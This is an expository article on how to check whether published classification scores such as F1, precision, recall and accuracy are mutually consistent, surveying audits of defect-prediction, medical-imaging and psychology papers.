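An F1 score computed from a single confusion matrix, or from pooled counts, must equal the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but an averaged F1 need not equal the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall.

In the five-fold example, the averaged precision is 0.7606 and the averaged recall is 0.7391. Their harmonic mean is 0.7497, but the averaged F1 is 0.7443. If a paper reported these three averages, its F1 would appear to be off by about 0.005, even though all three are correct.

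The gap arises because F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If a classifier has poor precision in one fold, that fold's F1 drops and lowers the averaged F1. Averaging precision across folds before computing F1 lets higher values from the other folds offset the low one.

Forman and Scholz give a more extreme example from a real text classifier in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*. About 1% of the 1,504 documents were positive, and the classifier produced many false positives in two of the four folds.

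| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 15 | 14 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Averaged | | | | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall is 0.73. The same predictions can therefore yield an F1 of 0.58, 0.69 or 0.73, depending on the averaging method, and all three methods are in use. Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most did not specify which one they used.

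If the classifier flags nothing in a fold, the precision for that fold is zero divided by zero. Some software counts the fold's F1 as zero, and some skips the fold. In another of their examples, skipping one fold raised the averaged F1 from 0.67 to 0.89.

The problem also arises when authors average over classes instead of folds. They treat each class in turn as the positive one, compute its scores, and combine them into a "macro F1". Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas with that name: one averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages.

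Their extreme case has two classes and 10,200 items, of which the classifier labels only 200 correctly. All 10,000 errors go in the same direction. One class then has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, and the other has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the averaged F1 is also 0.02. But precision and recall both average 0.505, so the harmonic mean of those averages is also 0.505.

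Opitz and Burst proved that the harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the averaged F1. For n classes with precision pᵢ and recall rᵢ, the gap is

1/(n Σᵢ(pᵢ + rᵢ)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢrⱼ − pⱼrᵢ)² / ((pᵢ + rᵢ)(pⱼ + rⱼ)),

leaving out any class whose precision and recall are both zero. The numerators are squares, so the gap cannot be negative. It is zero only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every class, and it can come as close to 0.5 as one likes.

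The algebra behind this formula uses only a list of precisions and recalls, so it holds for folds too. This gives readers a one-sided check where the integer test offers none. If precision, recall and F1 are all averaged over the same folds or classes, it is normal for the averaged F1 to be below the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall, but it cannot be above it by more than rounding can explain.

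Both formulas are still in use. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) lists papers from 2017 to 2022 that take the harmonic mean of the averages, and discusses a "weighted F1" that gives larger classes more weight. A "micro F1" pools the counts over the classes and equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label. For one three-class table, Baygin and colleagues get an averaged F1 of 0.707, a weighted F1 of 0.888 and a micro F1 of 0.890. A reader who doesn't know which formula a paper used can't say that its F1 is wrong.

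### How certain is a failed test?

In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Fazekas and Kovács write that false positives "cannot occur", meaning that the test never flags a possible result. Kovács and Fazekas call the evidence from a failed test "indisputable". They say that DConfusion, by contrast, can raise false alarms because it lets rounding errors build up and doesn't account for averaging.

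The criticism of DConfusion's arithmetic is fair, as the negative count on kc3 shows. A reader who took every such mismatch as proof of an error would reject some correct papers. But Bowes and colleagues did not treat that count as evidence against the paper, and small errors matter little when the aim is to compare models.

If scores fail the exact test, no possible table could have produced them under the assumptions the user entered. These assumptions include the class sizes, the definition of each score, the rounding and the method of averaging. A failure therefore shows that the scores and the assumptions cannot all be right, as Fazekas and Kovács acknowledge.

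In their example with 110 positive items, three correct scores fail the check because the class sizes are wrong. Correct scores can also fail if the reader assumes the wrong positive class, as with Elish and Elish, or assumes a standard formula that the authors did not use, as with Zhou and Leung.

Baygin and colleagues constructed an example in which the method of averaging matters. It has five folds of 100 items each, with 10 to 30 positive items per fold and 100 positive items in total. The pooled recall is 84/100, or 0.840, but the averaged recall is 0.847. The averaged scores passed when they tested them in mlscorecheck as averages, but the package reported an inconsistency when they tested the same scores as pooled ones. This is because a pooled recall on 100 positive items must have zero as its third decimal.

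They class this second outcome as "not assessable" instead of inconsistent, because the test assumed the wrong kind of score. On that view, a paper can't be checked if it gives neither its averaging method nor enough detail to try the alternatives.

Trying every usual method of averaging makes a false accusation less likely. Correct scores could still fail all the standard tests if the authors averaged in an unusual way, such as weighting the classes by size or leaving out folds with undefined scores, although according to mlscorecheck's documentation there are hardly any meaningful ways to average besides the usual ones.

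## How often do defect-prediction papers fail the check, or leave too little to check?

In 2012 Bowes and colleagues came across impossible results while trying to compare models, but they did not count them. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) counted such results in 49 papers on defect prediction for *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*. Of the results with enough information to check, 15% were inconsistent, and 16 of the 35 papers with checkable results had at least one inconsistent result. Neither figure generalizes easily to the whole field, partly because one paper supplied well over half of the inconsistent results.

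### Where the 49 papers came from

Three of the authors, Li, Shepperd and Guo, had originally collected the papers for *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* (2019), to find out whether unsupervised models predict defects as well as supervised ones. A supervised model learns from modules already labelled defective or clean. An unsupervised model works without labels, usually by sorting modules into clusters with similar measurements, and a rule or an expert then decides which clusters are defective. A team with no record of past defects can therefore use an unsupervised model, if it works well enough.

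Li and colleagues searched five databases in March 2018 and found 1,360 papers. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, followed citations to find more, and ended up with 49 papers published since January 2000. These papers contained 2,456 results, each roughly the performance of one model on one data set. Supervised models, which mostly served as a comparison, produced 1,509 of them.

Shepperd and colleagues call this a convenience sample, one they used because they already had it. Every paper in it tests at least one unsupervised method, so it is not representative of defect prediction, let alone of machine learning. It also leaves out some of the least detailed papers, because Li and colleagues only accepted those that reported enough for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many studies.

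The papers reported their results in many different scores. Li and colleagues wanted to compare them all on MCC, so they rebuilt the confusion matrix wherever they could. They took eight combinations of scores from Bowes and colleagues and added two that use F1. If a paper gives the prevalence d, the accuracy a and F1, then as a share of all items

TP = (1 − a) × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

This follows from the definition of F1, because the false positives and false negatives sum to the error rate, 1 − a. The prevalence then gives FN, and the accuracy gives TN. The other new combination is prevalence, precision p and F1, for which TP = p × d × F1 / (2p − F1).

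### The six rules

Li and colleagues marked a result as inconsistent if it broke any of six rules, and Shepperd and colleagues used the same rules and the same count.

| What makes a result inconsistent | Results |
|---|---|
| 1. A recomputed value is out of range, such as a negative TP or an MCC above 1 | 171 |
| 2. The recomputed prevalence is zero | 7 |
| 3. The recomputed prevalence differs from the stated one by more than 0.1 | 60 |
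| 4. A recomputed score differs from the published one by more than 0.05 | 3 |
| 5. A formula divides a non-zero number by zero | 19 |
| 6. The paper contradicts itself in some other obvious way | 2 |
| Total | 262 |

For rule 5, Li and colleagues give the example of a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 0.24 with an error rate of 0.13, which would also have to be 0.24. Their example for rule 6 is a 2010 paper by Sandhu and colleagues, which describes a data set with 134 buggy items but reports 46 true positives and 15 false negatives, or 61 buggy items in all. (Testing on only part of the data could explain this, but then the description is incomplete.)

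The tolerances in rules 3 and 4 are generous. Bowes and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.01 between recomputed and published scores, and Li and colleagues widened this to 0.05. The allowance of 0.1 for prevalence is even more generous when few modules are faulty. If a paper reports that 12% of its modules are faulty, its scores pass if they imply any prevalence from 2% to 22%. The earlier example of 1,000 modules, with a recall of 0.800, a false positive rate of 0.100 and an impossible accuracy of 0.880, would also pass. Those scores imply a prevalence of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the rule flags only differences greater than 0.1.

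Rules 1 and 2 have the opposite weakness. As worded, rule 1 has no margin for rounding, so it would flag the true negative share of −0.0002 that rounding alone could produce on the kc3 data set. Rule 2 can go wrong when faults are very rare. For example, if 0.4% of modules are faulty, the false positive rate is 0.10 and the false negative rate is 0.30, then the error rate is 0.1008. A paper may print this as 0.10, which equals the false positive rate, so the formula for prevalence gives zero.

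Shepperd and colleagues say the DConfusion tool handles rounding errors, which may have prevented some of these false alarms. Still, rules 1 and 2 account for 178 of the 262 inconsistent results, and the totals don't show how many of those were only just out of range. Li and colleagues put their data online, so someone could find out by running these results through the later interval test.

### How many results failed

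The results table in Shepperd and colleagues gives shares of all 2,456 results. The last column below gives shares of only the results they could check.

| Outcome | Results | Share of all results | Share of checkable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| Consistent | 1,479 | 60.2% | 85.0% |
| Not checkable | 715 | 29.1% | |

The figure of 10.7% is too low as an error rate because it counts every uncheckable result as if it had passed. Dividing by the 1,741 checkable results gives 15%. (The text of the same paper puts the uncheckable results at 823, as do Li and colleagues, which would make the rate 262 out of 1,633, or 16%.)

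Even 15% may understate the failure rate among results that had a real chance of failing. A paper that reports only prevalence, recall and false positive rate gives enough information to rebuild the matrix, so its result counts as checkable. But any three values between 0 and 1 produce a possible matrix, so the result can hardly fail. A contradiction is possible only if the paper reports a further score, or a combination such as prevalence, precision and recall, which can imply a negative count.

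### One paper with 165 inconsistent results

The number of results per paper ranged from 1 to 751, with a median of 12, so the largest paper counts as much in a per-result rate as about 60 typical ones. The inconsistent results were also concentrated in a few papers. One paper had 165 of the 262, two others had 30 and 19, and the remaining 13 papers shared 48.

Results within a paper usually come from the same code, data and understanding of the scores, so a single mistake, such as a wrong formula in a script, can make a whole table wrong. The 165 inconsistent results may well have one cause. If so, counting them separately greatly exaggerates how many mistakes researchers made. Excluding them lowers the rate from 15% to about 6% (97 out of 1,576).

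The same paper distorts a comparison that Li and colleagues made between publishers. They looked up each publisher on lists of "predatory" journals and conferences, which charge authors but do little real peer review. (They note that other researchers have questioned these lists.)

| Publisher | Checkable papers | Papers with an inconsistent result | Checkable results | Inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
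| On a predatory list | 14 | 6 (43%) | 238 | 174 (73%) |
| Not on a list | 21 | 10 (48%) | 1,395 | 88 (6%) |

The listed publishers look much worse than the others when counted by result, but slightly better when counted by paper, though there are too few papers for the difference by paper to mean anything. The paper with 165 inconsistent results must be in the top row, because the bottom row has only 88 altogether. The other five papers in the top row therefore have only nine inconsistent results between them. Li and colleagues also point out that a few papers with very many results skew the comparison.

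The per-paper rate better shows how often a reader will encounter a paper with a problem. Of the 35 checkable papers, 16 (46%) had a problem. The 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 62% if these papers were a random sample, but they are not.

A per-paper rate has its own drawback, since a paper with more results has more chances to fail. If each result independently had a 5% chance of being inconsistent, a paper with 12 results would have a 46% chance of containing at least one inconsistent result. Nearly half of papers can therefore fail the check even when most of their results are consistent.

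### The headline figure of 22 papers

Shepperd and colleagues report demonstrable errors in 22 of the 49 papers (45%). This total includes a kind of error unrelated to confusion matrices.

Researchers often use a significance test to decide whether one classifier beats another. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. A team that runs 100 such tests on equally good classifiers should expect about five false findings, so it needs to correct for this with a stricter threshold for each test. Thirteen of the 49 papers used significance tests, and the number of tests per paper ranged from 1 to 2,000, with a median of 100. Of the twelve papers that ran more than one test, five corrected all of them, six corrected none, and one corrected some but left 84 uncorrected.

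Shepperd and colleagues counted the last seven as errors. One of them also had an inconsistent matrix, so the total is 16 + 7 − 1 = 22. Three of the seven belong to papers whose matrices they could not check. The 45% figure is therefore reasonable as the share of papers with at least one error of either kind, but it is not the rate at which papers fail a consistency check. It is close to 16 out of 35 only by coincidence.

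### Results that left too little to check

Fourteen of the 49 papers reported too little for Shepperd and colleagues to check their confusion matrices. The share of papers with inconsistent results would be 33% if all 14 were consistent and 61% if none were. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that the unchecked results resemble the checked ones, because authors who report less may also make more errors.

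Results were often uncheckable because of the scores that papers reported. The most common scores among these results were the area under the ROC curve and Popt, which measures how well a model helps a team with limited time for inspections. Neither can be converted back into a confusion matrix. In a 2016 paper, for example, Zhang, Zheng and two others tested a clustering method on 26 data sets and found that it did better than most of its rivals. They reported only the area under the curve, so Li and colleagues had to leave the method, one of the most promising, out of their main comparison.

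In 25 of the 49 papers, Li and colleagues also found no statement of whether cross-validation was used. A reader who wants to check averaged scores needs to know this first.

This was apparently nothing new. Of the 208 studies in an older review by Hall and colleagues, only 36 reported enough about their context and methods to be included in the quantitative synthesis. The criteria covered much more than scores, so the 36 are not a count of checkable papers.

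### What the review did with the inconsistent results

Li and colleagues removed the 262 inconsistent results and kept the other 2,194, including those they could not check. Because they removed individual results rather than whole papers, 47 of the 49 papers still contributed results. Dropping every paper with an inconsistent result would have left only 33 papers. This kept a lot of data, but they had to assume that whatever went wrong in one row of a table did not affect the rows that passed.

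For their main question, they first counted each paper as one vote for supervised or unsupervised models, based on the best score available, so that they could include papers that reported only the area under the curve. Of the 28 papers that tested both kinds of model, they excluded two because all the supervised results were inconsistent. The remaining 26 showed no clear advantage for either kind.

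Votes don't measure the size of a difference, so Li and colleagues then compared MCC values directly, using 1,178 results from publishers not on the predatory lists. They computed all these values from the papers' reported figures. Again, the two kinds of model performed about equally well. This result calls for caution because only three of the 28 papers clearly reported tuning their supervised models, and untuned models are easier to match.

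### When a different score changes the winner

A paper can pass every check and still mislead readers through its choice of score. *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (Yao and Shepperd, 2021) extended Yao's earlier comparison of F1 and MCC from 8 studies to 38. In 2,737 of 12,471 comparisons (22%), one classifier had the higher F1 and the other had the higher MCC.

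In extreme cases, F1 can be high while MCC is around or below zero. Yao and Shepperd list every possible confusion matrix for 40 items, including one with a TP of 35, an FP of 1, an FN of 4 and a TN of 0. Its F1 is 0.93, yet the classifier does slightly worse than guessing, since it catches 90% of the positive items but also flags the only negative one. Yao also noticed a group of published results with nearly perfect F1 scores and MCC values around or below zero, all from one data set in which more than 95% of the components were defective. Yao wondered whether the classes had been swapped, but such F1 scores can occur without a swap, because a classifier that flags every component in this data set has an F1 of at least 0.97.

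Changes of direction were more common when the two classifiers had similar F1 scores. Yao and Shepperd split the comparisons into three groups by the size of the difference in F1.

| Difference in F1 | Comparisons | Direction changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

They write that a difference in the smallest group, below 0.031, is as likely as not to point the wrong way. They misread their figure of 0.502, which is odds, as a probability. Odds of 0.502 mean that about one comparison changed direction for every two that didn't, or about one in three comparisons.

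Their confidence interval for the overall rate, from 21.9% to 22.0%, is also much too narrow. The usual formula gives about 21.2% to 22.7%, and even that assumes the comparisons are independent, which they aren't, since one paper supplied 1,890 of them and another only 6. The overall rate of 22% is still a useful description of these 38 papers.

Yao and Shepperd call the changed results erroneous because they consider MCC the sounder measure. A manager who cares only about faults found and false alarms raised might reasonably disagree, since F1 measures just those.

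All 38 papers reported both F1 and MCC, so Yao and Shepperd did not need to rebuild any matrices. They excluded 69 other papers for not giving both scores. Some of those could have been included through reconstruction, because precision and recall are enough to compute MCC if the prevalence is known, and many defect papers use public data sets from which prevalence can be calculated. Yao and Shepperd recommend that future meta-analysts derive other scores this way instead of relying on F1, and they cite DConfusion as a way to do so. One of their 38 papers is the 2012 paper by Bowes and colleagues on recomputing the matrix, though it contributed only six results.

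### A newer audit of different problems

In *An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (2026), Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues examined more recent work with a better sample. Shepperd and several others from the 2019 study took part. The team searched the Scopus database, drew 20 relevant papers at random from each year from 2019 to 2023, and added one that they had used for training. Two people read each of the 100 randomly drawn papers. The team estimates that Scopus contains about 1,585 defect prediction experiments from those five years, so the 101 papers cover roughly 6% of them.

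They looked for nine issues and found 427 instances. The median paper had four, and only one paper had none.

| Issue | Papers out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No link to the analysis code | 82 |
| Problematic use of F1 or accuracy | 68 |
| No information on how much results varied | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Low score for reproducibility | 42 |
| No adequate link to the data | 34 |
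| No clear use of unseen test data | 31 |
| Several significance tests without correction | 18 |

These issues differ from the errors the 2019 study looked for, because a paper can be behind a paywall or report F1 and still have correct results. Comparing the one paper without issues with the 33 papers in which the 2019 study detected no inconsistencies therefore doesn't show that the field got worse. Destefanis and colleagues saw no sign of improvement over the five years their sample covers.

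Of the 101 papers, 67 (66.3%) linked to their data or identified it precisely, but only 19 (18.8%) linked to their code. Of the 67, 24 had at least one broken link. With the data but not the code, a reader can often look up the class sizes, provided the authors did not filter the data first, but cannot tell how the authors averaged their scores.

Destefanis and colleagues also counted which scores the papers reported. Of the 101 papers, four were about predicting numbers, such as fault counts, and the other 97 were about classifiers.

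| Score | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| F1 | 61 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 53 |
| Recall | 52 |
| Precision | 43 |
| Accuracy | 38 |
| MCC | 17 |
| Specificity | 10 |

The median paper used three scores. If one of them is the area under the curve, the reader can at best rebuild the matrix from the other two, and usually has no score left to check it against. The totals don't show how many papers used a combination of scores that allows a proper check.

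Destefanis and colleagues did not check whether the reported confusion matrices were consistent. They list this as a limitation of their audit and suggest that future audits use automated tools to do it. The 2019 inconsistency rate is therefore still the most recent estimate for defect prediction, and it covers papers published no later than March 2018.

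## What has the same kind of check found in other fields?

In some areas of medicine, many papers report scores on the same public test set. An auditor then knows the class sizes even if a paper leaves them out, and can apply the same check to every paper. In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), Kovács and Fazekas checked 100 papers this way and found that scores printed side by side were often calculated on different sets of pixels.

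### Blood vessels in the retina

The 100 papers are about algorithms that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Each algorithm labels every pixel as vessel (positive) or background (negative). Most researchers test on DRIVE, a data set of 20 training and 20 test images in which people have marked the vessels by hand. Since everyone has the same test images, researchers usually rank a new algorithm by comparing its scores with those in earlier papers.

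The photographs are rectangular, but the eye's image fills only a disk in the middle. The pixels outside the disk, about 31% of the total, contain no vessels, and an algorithm can easily label them all correctly. Some authors leave these pixels out of the evaluation, while others count them as true negatives.

If a is the accuracy inside the disk and o is the share of pixels outside it, the accuracy over the whole photograph is

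a + o(1 − a).

One human annotator has an accuracy of 0.9473 inside the disk and 0.9636 over the whole photograph. The annotator makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the second figure is calculated over more pixels. Specificity rises for the same reason. Recall stays the same because there are no vessels outside the disk to find or miss.

This can reverse a ranking. An algorithm with an accuracy of 0.9600 over all pixels would seem to beat the annotator's 0.9473, but its accuracy inside the disk would be only 1 − 0.0400/0.69, or 0.942.

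A reader can often tell from a paper's scores which pixels they cover. The prevalence of vessels can be calculated from accuracy, recall and specificity, and including the outside pixels lowers it by 31%. Kovács and Fazekas therefore ran early versions of their integer tests twice on each paper, once for each region.

| Region that fits the scores | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the disk | 36 |
| Only the whole photograph | 28 |
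| Neither | 36 |

(In their later paper on the general method, Fazekas and Kovács put the last group at about 30% of the scores.) They concluded that 91 of the papers ranked algorithms by scores that were not comparable. Only 29 papers said which region they had used, and the scores matched the statement in 15 of those. Asking authors to name the region would help, but readers would still have to check that the scores match it.

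The 28 papers in the middle row may contain no arithmetic mistakes. Counting all the pixels is a poor choice because it rewards an algorithm for recognizing the edge of the photograph, but the scores are correct for that choice. They become misleading when someone puts them in a table next to scores computed only on the disk. The 36 papers in the last row may have used some other region or an unusual way of averaging, or misprinted a number.

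The scores in the middle group can also be corrected, which is unusual after a failed check. Anyone with the data set can count the pixels outside the disk, subtract them from the true negatives and recompute the scores. Kovács and Fazekas did this and published a corrected ranking.

Their work began separately from the audits of defect prediction. The test of 100 papers grew out of work in 2016, when Kovács and Hajdu used published scores to estimate how many pixels other authors had counted. The same ambiguity could affect other tasks on retinal images, such as finding the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. According to Kovács and Fazekas, the *mlscorecheck* package now has ready-made tests for seven retinal data sets, so an auditor would not have to enter the class sizes by hand.

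### Synthetic patients in the test set

Another shared data set, released in 2008, contains recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies. Thirty-eight ended in preterm birth (before 37 weeks), and 262 did not. Doctors would like to predict preterm birth from such recordings. This is still hard, yet many papers reported nearly perfect results on these data.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, traced many of those results to a data leak, in which information about the test items reached the classifier during training. The leak came from oversampling, a common remedy when one class is small. Oversampling adds synthetic positive records that resemble the real ones, so the classifier trains on roughly equal classes.

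Oversampling does no harm if researchers set the test records aside first and build synthetic records only from the training records. If they oversample before splitting the data, the training set can contain synthetic records based on a real record in the test set, so the classifier is tested on a record that closely resembles ones it trained on. Some synthetic records also end up in the test set, where they resemble real records that the classifier trained on.

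Vandewiele and colleagues show how much oversampling before the train-test split can inflate results. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so a classifier should do no better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5. The area was 0.49 without oversampling, 0.48 with oversampling after the split, and 0.95 with oversampling before the split.

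They then went through the literature on the 300 recordings and found 24 machine learning studies. They suspected 11 of oversampling too early and reimplemented them all, which meant programming more than fifty measurements of the signals. Six of these studies reported an area under the curve for the full set of recordings.

| Study | Published | Reimplemented with the leak | Reimplemented without the leak |
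|---|---|---|---|
| Fergus and colleagues, 2013 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2015 | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Idowu and colleagues, 2015 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2016 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Fergus and colleagues, 2016 | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| Jager and colleagues, 2018 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

They could come close to the published results only by oversampling before splitting the data. Where a paper left out details, they filled them in as favourably as they could, so the low figures in the last column are unlikely to come from a careless reimplementation.

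Fazekas and Kovács later reached the same conclusion about one of the 11 papers using only its published scores. Acharya and colleagues (2017) had reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. They mentioned oversampling the positive records to 244 but did not make clear whether the extra records were used only for training.

If 38 of 300 records are positive, the accuracy should be about 0.127 × 0.9139 + 0.873 × 0.9733, or 0.966, which is two percentage points above the printed value. Very uneven folds could account for some of the gap, so Fazekas and Kovács listed all 918 ways of distributing the records over five folds and found that none fits the scores. With 244 positive records, there are about 2.6 million ways, and the 962nd one they tried fits.

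The arrangement that fits has 1, 4, 40, 99 and 100 positive records in the five folds. It proves that the scores are possible on the enlarged data set, but shuffling would be very unlikely to produce such folds. Pooling the counts gives a more natural match. If the classifier correctly labeled 223 of 244 positive records and 255 of 262 negative ones, the recall is 0.9139, the specificity is 0.9733 and the accuracy, 478 out of 506, is 0.9447. All three match the paper to the last digit. Pooling can't produce the reported recall on the original data set, which has only 38 positive records, because the recall would be 0.8947 with 34 correct and 0.9211 with 35.

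The two investigations rest on different evidence, though they are not wholly independent because Kovács is an author of both. The numerical check takes far less work but has a narrower reach. Fazekas and Kovács demonstrate it on one paper. For seven of the 11 papers, Vandewiele and colleagues set out to reproduce an area under the curve, so an auditor would need other scores from those papers to run the check. Only the reimplementation could show how poorly the methods perform once the leak is removed.

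Vandewiele and colleagues judged three of the 24 studies sound, and these had much more modest results. They quote a recall of 0.6842 and a specificity of 0.7133 for one of them, by Janjarasjitt. The recall is 26 out of 38, but no whole number out of 262 gives the specificity, since 186 gives 0.7099 and 187 gives 0.7137. However, 0.7133 equals 214 out of the combined 300, so the figure may be the accuracy, mislabelled either in the original or in the quotation.

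### Skin lesions

Fazekas and Kovács also tried their method on the classification of skin lesions from photographs, a field where they knew of no earlier audit. They took the ten most-cited papers from a 2021 survey. Three were unsuitable because, for example, they were about outlining lesions rather than classifying them, or gave too little detail about the data. The other seven contained 139 sets of scores, most consisting of the accuracy, recall and specificity of one version of an algorithm.

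Two papers passed completely. Three had a few inconsistent sets (1 of 18, 3 of 27 and 2 of 32), which could be misprints. The last two had a more serious problem.

All 20 sets of scores in a 2018 paper by Harangi failed the check. Some had an accuracy higher than both the recall and the specificity, which is impossible at any prevalence. Fazekas and Kovács tested two possible explanations, that Harangi had swapped the accuracy and specificity columns and that the melanoma accuracies left out one of the two other kinds of lesion in the data set, but neither made the scores consistent.

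In a 2020 paper by Al-masni and colleagues, four of the eight sets of scores failed the check. Al-masni and colleagues said that they had treated each class in turn as the positive one and averaged the results, weighted by class size. The "recall" in their tables is then an average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence, which equals the accuracy, and the "specificity" is a mixture without a common name. Fazekas and Kovács found that this reading removes the contradictions. They still count the scores as inconsistent with the usual definitions, which is reasonable if the question is whether a reader can compare them with those in other papers, but it would be unfair to call the scores wrong.

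In all, 30 of the 139 sets of scores (22%) were inconsistent, and 20 of those came from Harangi's paper. Seven papers chosen for their citations can't give an error rate for the field, but they do show that heavy citation doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the numbers. Fazekas and Kovács point out that later authors have repeated these scores in their own comparisons.

### Quantum intrusion detection

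In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) set out to recover results rather than catch errors. They studied intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in computer network traffic, so attacks are the positive class. These systems used quantum machine learning, in which part of the computation runs on a quantum computer or, more often, on a simulation of one. The researchers wanted each detector's false positive rate and recall at the same setting, because a detector can easily improve one at the expense of the other.

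The researchers started from 25 articles that an earlier survey had selected. They excluded two that used no quantum component, could not determine whether two others qualified, and kept 21. By 24 October 2026 they had obtained enough of the text to study the methods of 15. Only five articles had usable results, covering 24 combinations of detector, setting and data set. Nineteen of these combinations had a complete confusion matrix, one had a partial matrix and four had a matrix of percentages.

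The team could not access the full text of six of the missing articles, so it is unknown whether they contain enough information. Of the other ten, some gave only F1 or other summary scores, some did not give the number of items in each class, and some did not make clear which class was which or which side of the matrix held the true labels. In one case, the team could not retrieve the images of the matrices.

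Unlike Bowes and colleagues, who studied defect prediction, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues chose not to infer missing counts from rounded accuracy, precision and recall. Their five out of 15 is therefore a count of articles that published usable matrices, and algebra might recover more. They warn against applying their fractions to the whole field because the survey had already screened the articles for quality. An AI coding assistant did much of the extraction and the second check, though the researchers say they validated the results themselves.

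The clearest comparison comes from a 2024 article by Elsedimy and colleagues, with 9,251 harmless items and 11,332 attacks in the test set.

| | False alarms | False positive rate | Missed attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum support vector machine | 308 | 3.3% | 716 | 93.7% |
| Random forest (not quantum) | 636 | 6.9% | 685 | 94.0% |

The quantum model halves the false alarms but misses 31 more attacks. It beats the article's three other conventional models on both rates. However, the article describes an 80/20 split between training and test data, while the counts imply 75/25, and two of the counts quoted in its text come from the training data.

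In the other articles, small omissions limit what a reader can recover. Kim and Madhavi (2024) print a complete row for harmless items, with 12 false alarms out of 6,000, so the false positive rate is 0.2%. Their attack rows should add up to 4,000 but add up to 3,985, so the recall is anywhere from 99.4% to 99.8%, depending on how the other 15 attacks were classified. Kalinin and Krundyshev (2023) print only percentages for each type of attack. Without the number of attacks of each type, a reader can't weight the percentages, and the overall recall of their quantum models could be anywhere from 96% to 100%, even before allowing for rounding. In a 2024 article by Küçükkara and colleagues, the matrices show that the column headings for precision and recall are swapped.

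### Error rates in psychology

Psychologists have run related checks on a much larger scale, though on other statistics. *The GRIM Test* introduced a check on means, which works because only certain means are possible when a given number of people answer in whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Of 260 recent articles in leading journals, 71 could be tested, and 36 of those (51%) appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, including 16 with several.

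*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) checked published p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Papers normally print the p-value next to the numbers it is calculated from, so a program called statcheck can recompute it. Statcheck found usable results in 16,695 of 30,717 articles, and 8,273 of those (49.6%) had at least one p-value that did not match the recomputed one. Of the roughly 258,000 p-values checked, 9.7% did not match.

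With the 46% from defect prediction, it is tempting to conclude that about half of all papers in any field contain an impossible number.

| Field | Papers tested | Papers with an inconsistency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect prediction | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| Retinal vessels | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Psychology, means | 71 | 36 | 51% |
| Psychology, p-values | 16,695 | 8,273 | 50% |

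The rates depend too much on how each audit worked to support that. Kovács and Fazekas failed a retinal paper only if its scores fitted neither region. If they had required the scores to fit the disk, 64 papers would have failed instead of 36. The defect prediction audit allowed far more leeway in the prevalence than an exact test would. Statcheck is stricter than a human reader in some ways. For example, it counts "p = .000" as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero. In 49 articles, it marked 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent, while other researchers checking by hand had marked 4.3%.

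Papers that report more results are also more likely to contain at least one inconsistent result. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 57.6% of articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, the highest share of the eight journals that Nuijten and colleagues studied. Yet on average only 9.0% of the p-values in each article were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates. More of the journal's articles had an inconsistency because they contained more p-values, with a median of 19 compared with 11 overall.

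The inconsistencies also differ in their consequences. Nuijten and colleagues counted gross errors, where the printed p-value and the recomputed one fall on opposite sides of 0.05. They found gross errors in 12.9% of the articles, about a quarter of those with any inconsistency. Gross errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Authors may be less likely to double-check a result they were hoping for, or journals may be more likely to publish it.

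## How much does passing or failing the check prove?

Each failure the audits count shows that the scores and the description of the test cannot all be right, but it does not prove that the experiment was bad. A pass shows only that at least one confusion matrix would give those scores, so an unsound experiment can also pass.

### Four possible outcomes

Baygin and colleagues sort the outcomes of a check into four classes and give constructed examples of each.

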